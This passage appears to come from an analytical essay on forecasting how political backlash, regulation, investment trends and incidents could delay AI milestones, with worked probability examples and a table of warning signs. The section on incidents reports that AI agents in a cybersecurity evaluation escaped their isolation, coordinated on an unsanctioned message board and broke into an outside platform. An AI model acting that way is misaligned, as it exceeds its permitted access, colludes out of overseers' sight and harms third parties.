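| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changes | 60% | 100% | – | 5 years | 0 |
| Moderate slowdown | 30% | 70% | 3 years | 5.9 years | 0.27 years |
| Severe slowdown | 10% | 40% | 5 years | 8 years | 0.30 years |

In the moderate case, three years at 70% of the usual pace produce 2.1 years' worth of progress. The remaining 2.9 years' worth takes 2.9 years, for a total of 5.9. In the severe case, five slow years produce only two years' worth of progress, and the remaining three years' worth brings the total to eight years. The mean arrival time is about 5.6 years, but the median stays at five because the probability of no slowdown is more than 50%.

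The severe slowdown has only a 10% probability, yet it accounts for more than half of the average delay. Moving ten percentage points of probability from "nothing changes" to the moderate case would add about one month to the mean, while moving them to the severe case would add nearly four. Even a 1% chance of a 50-year halt would add six months, almost as much as the two slowdowns combined. Forecasters should therefore think hard about unlikely but long restrictions, and they shouldn't report only a mean, because one remote possibility can dominate it.

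The median stays at five years only because the example treats the trend date as certain. If the milestone were instead equally likely to arrive at any time between two and eight years from now without a slowdown, the same three scenarios would also raise the median to about 5.6 years. The chance of reaching the milestone within five years would fall from 50% to about 40%, and the chance of it taking more than eight years would rise from zero to about 10%. These probabilities are more useful than the mean for most decisions.

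Real forecasts can have much longer tails. In December 2025 Lifland's median date for the full automation of coding was mid-2032, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. He set his dates later than the model's mainly because the model might be wrong and data might run short. A forecaster who adds backlash to a distribution like this should check whether its tail already allows for unknown obstacles.

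### Where the simple method goes wrong

Past growth rates already reflect past resistance, so the scenarios should cover only what is new. In Pew's surveys, about half of Americans have been more concerned than excited about AI since 2023. Progress sped up during those years, so concern at that level is no reason to expect a slower trend. Governors' promises to pause construction are new, and so is the prospect that the largest companies' capital expenditure will exceed their cash from operations.

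Brakes can also be correlated, because the same shock can affect votes, share prices and sales. Suppose that new laws, a loss of funding and weak sales each have a 10% chance of happening, and that each would reduce the pace of progress by 20%. If they are independent, there is a 27% chance of at least one but only a 0.1% chance of all three. If they always occur together, there is a 10% chance of all three, which would cut progress to about half its usual pace. The average pace is about 94% of the usual pace in the first case and 95% in the second, but a severe slowdown is a hundred times as likely in the second.

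The brakes are probably only partly correlated. The November elections hurt data-centre suppliers' shares but not those of the companies that pay for data centres, and OpenAI's sales stalled mainly for a separate reason, an unpopular model. Some brakes even weaken others. If investors abandon new data centres, for example, local opponents have less to campaign against.

Opposition may also grow as AI improves. Leicht expects friction to rise with the speed of progress. He contrasts the automation of weaving, which came suddenly and led to violent uprisings, with that of agriculture, which was slow enough for people to move and find other work. A forecaster who agrees with him should give slowdowns a higher probability in scenarios where AI advances faster, rather than add a fixed number of years to every forecast.

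Incidents could increase opposition more abruptly. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

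The break-in had little visible effect on customers or public opinion. OpenAI's revenue kept growing quickly that quarter, and the share of Americans who thought AI was developing too fast was about the same in polls before and after the attack. But nobody died in it, and many people had probably never heard of Hugging Face.

Forecasters can also use estimates of how likely a worse incident is. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050 and, if it happened, a 50% chance that it would come by 2035, which together imply about a 31% chance by 2035. If a third of such events led to a severe slowdown, that alone would justify putting the probability of such a slowdown at about 10%, although the one-third is a guess. The survey closed in June, before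 the break-in, so the experts might give higher figures now.

A brake can cause much less delay if it starts late. In the worked example, both slowdowns start immediately. If they started after four years, only one year's worth of progress would remain, which would take about 1.4 years in the moderate case and 2.5 in the severe case. The mean arrival time would therefore fall from about 5.6 years to 5.3. Slowdowns that started after five years would cause no delay.

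The construction pauses mainly threaten capacity due in 2028, and the SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth could hardly begin before autumn 2028. But Lifland and colleagues calculate that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*. In that case, neither the pauses nor the law could do much to delay it unless investors cut research budgets in advance.

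For someone who expects AGI in 2050, a one-year pause in 2028 also matters little, because a year is a small part of the wait. A lasting slowdown matters far more. If progress ran at 70% of trend from now on, a milestone 24 years away would take about 34 years.

### Forces that keep AI moving

Rivalry between the United States and China gives both governments a reason to resist restrictions. Genewein and colleagues describe a kind of selection among states, in which those that adopt powerful technologies tend to survive and expand while others lose influence, whether or not the technology is good for people. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind. Governments that wanted lasting restraint would therefore need ways to check each other's data centres.

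The AI race between America and China has so far been less intense than some forecasters expected. *AI 2027* depicted China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and prioritizing compute. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that this did not seem to have happened. They cite an estimate that Chinese models are about four months behind, though they suspect the true gap is larger. Minevich thinks slower construction would narrow America's lead without ending it. Politicians who agree with him can accept some delay without feeling that they have let China win.

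Rivalry can also lead governments to restrict AI companies. On 12 June 2026 the US government used its export-control powers to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Such an order denies a developer foreign revenue, even if it is meant to protect the American lead.

Armed forces can provide money and political protection, but they also want to use AI, which takes chips that could otherwise go to research. Leicht points out that a government in an arms race would not reserve all its compute for research, because its rival might put existing systems to military use first. He also doubts that secret military projects could justify the investment AI needs. Analysts expect five technology companies to make $1.08 trillion in capital expenditures in 2027, more than the US military budget for 2025. Military demand could keep a few projects going through a crash,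 but it could hardly replace commercial investment.

Federal support is strongest for construction. President Trump can veto a moratorium until January 2029, and Democrats don't have the votes to override him. Minevich still expects Congress to pass a good deal of regulation, though he sees the veto as the main uncertainty. Leicht is less sure that the White House would stay on the industry's side. If AI eliminated many jobs, he thinks an administration that had promised to protect them would probably crack down, and that its opponents would gain votes if it didn't.

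People's growing dependence on AI makes restrictions more disruptive. Barnett counts it among the obstacles that governments would find difficult to reverse, but he thinks they could reverse AI companies' political influence. Dependence protects the use of AI more than its progress, though. The international agreement he describes would ban the largest training runs but let people keep using existing models. The same distinction matters when reading other forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls regulation "a very strong argument" for a longer gap between the development of very capable AI and its wide use.

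More people may come to oppose AI, but restrictions on training may also become harder to enforce. Even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, threefold a year, a model that takes the full legal limit of compute to train today would take only a twenty-seventh of that in three years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit and monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, or restrict research as well.

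### The case for a large or a small adjustment

Klee and Miller argue for the largest adjustments, and Leicht makes a more moderate case. Their best argument is that every year the AI industry needs investors to lend more, customers to pay more and communities to accept more data centres, and it could be in trouble if any of them refused. Opposition has already changed elections, even though AI has caused few measurable job losses. A technology can also stall despite government support, as American nuclear power did.

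Someone convinced by this might give a 30% probability to the worked example's severe slowdown and 40% to the moderate one. The mean arrival time would then be 6.3 years and the median 5.9.

Fewer people have argued for a small numerical adjustment. Morgan Stanley's analysts come close for construction, since they expect only about 8% of America's 2028 additions to slip into 2029. One of Miller's readers also doubted that backlash would slow AI much overall. Lifland and colleagues deliberately leave slowdowns out of their forecast, but that doesn't put them in this group, because they don't necessarily think slowdowns are unlikely.

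The best argument for a small adjustment is that AI developers' losses from resistance have so far been small compared with their growth. Losing 10% of compute sets developers back about six weeks if growth then resumes. Companies can also move projects, outbid other users for chips or find more efficient methods. Someone convinced by this might give the severe slowdown a 3% probability and the moderate one 12%, for a mean of 5.2 years.

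The case for a small adjustment is stronger for milestones due before 2028, because few of the proposed limits could take effect in time. Severe slowdowns deserve more weight in forecasts for the early 2030s, because Trump will no longer be able to veto bills and the industry will have had to raise far more money.

### Signs that should change a forecast

The revenue threshold comes from Kokotajlo, who said in December 2025 that he would expect AI sooner if the industry's revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and later if it doubled or grew more slowly. The six-month limit for Texas comes from SemiAnalysis, and the definition of a major incident comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. The other thresholds in the table are round numbers based on recent trends.

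| Sign | Position in late 2026 | Suggests a slowdown | Suggests little effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue growth | About fivefold | Twofold or less | Fourfold or more |
| Capital expenditure plans of five big technology companies for 2027 | Analysts expect $1.08 trillion | Under $880 billion | Over $1 trillion |
| Time for quarterly sales of AI computing power to double | 9 months | 18 months or more | 12 months or less |
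| Extra interest that strong companies pay over the government's rate | Under 1 percentage point | Over 2 points for several months | Under 1 point |
| Pause on permits in Texas | Promised for January 2027 | Lasts over six months | Ends within six months |
| US law on frontier AI | Three main proposals, none passed | Limits on compute or capability growth | Testing before release only |
| Response to a major AI incident | Lawsuits after the July break-in | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, followed by limits on development | New rules for particular uses only |
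| American attitudes and use | About half more concerned than excited, use rising | Concern above 60% and use falling | Use still rising |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. Revenue can fall because developers cut prices, and a technology company may spend less because its suppliers deliver late. A forecaster should therefore react more strongly to several signs together than to one, especially if they have different causes. Three signs that follow from one market crash shouldn't count as independent evidence.

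How far a sign should move a forecast depends on how much more likely the sign is if a slowdown is coming than if one isn't. In the worked example, the two slowdowns together have a 40% probability, or odds of two to three. If a forecaster sees a sign that is three times as likely before a slowdown as otherwise, the odds become two to one and the probability rises to about 67%. If the moderate slowdown remains three times as likely as the severe one, the mean arrival time rises from about 5.6 years to just under six.

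The earliest of these signs will come in the first weeks of 2027, when Hinojosa takes office in Texas and the largest technology companies report their results and spending plans. A loss of investment could take another year or more to show up in tests of AI capability, because data centres take so long to build.
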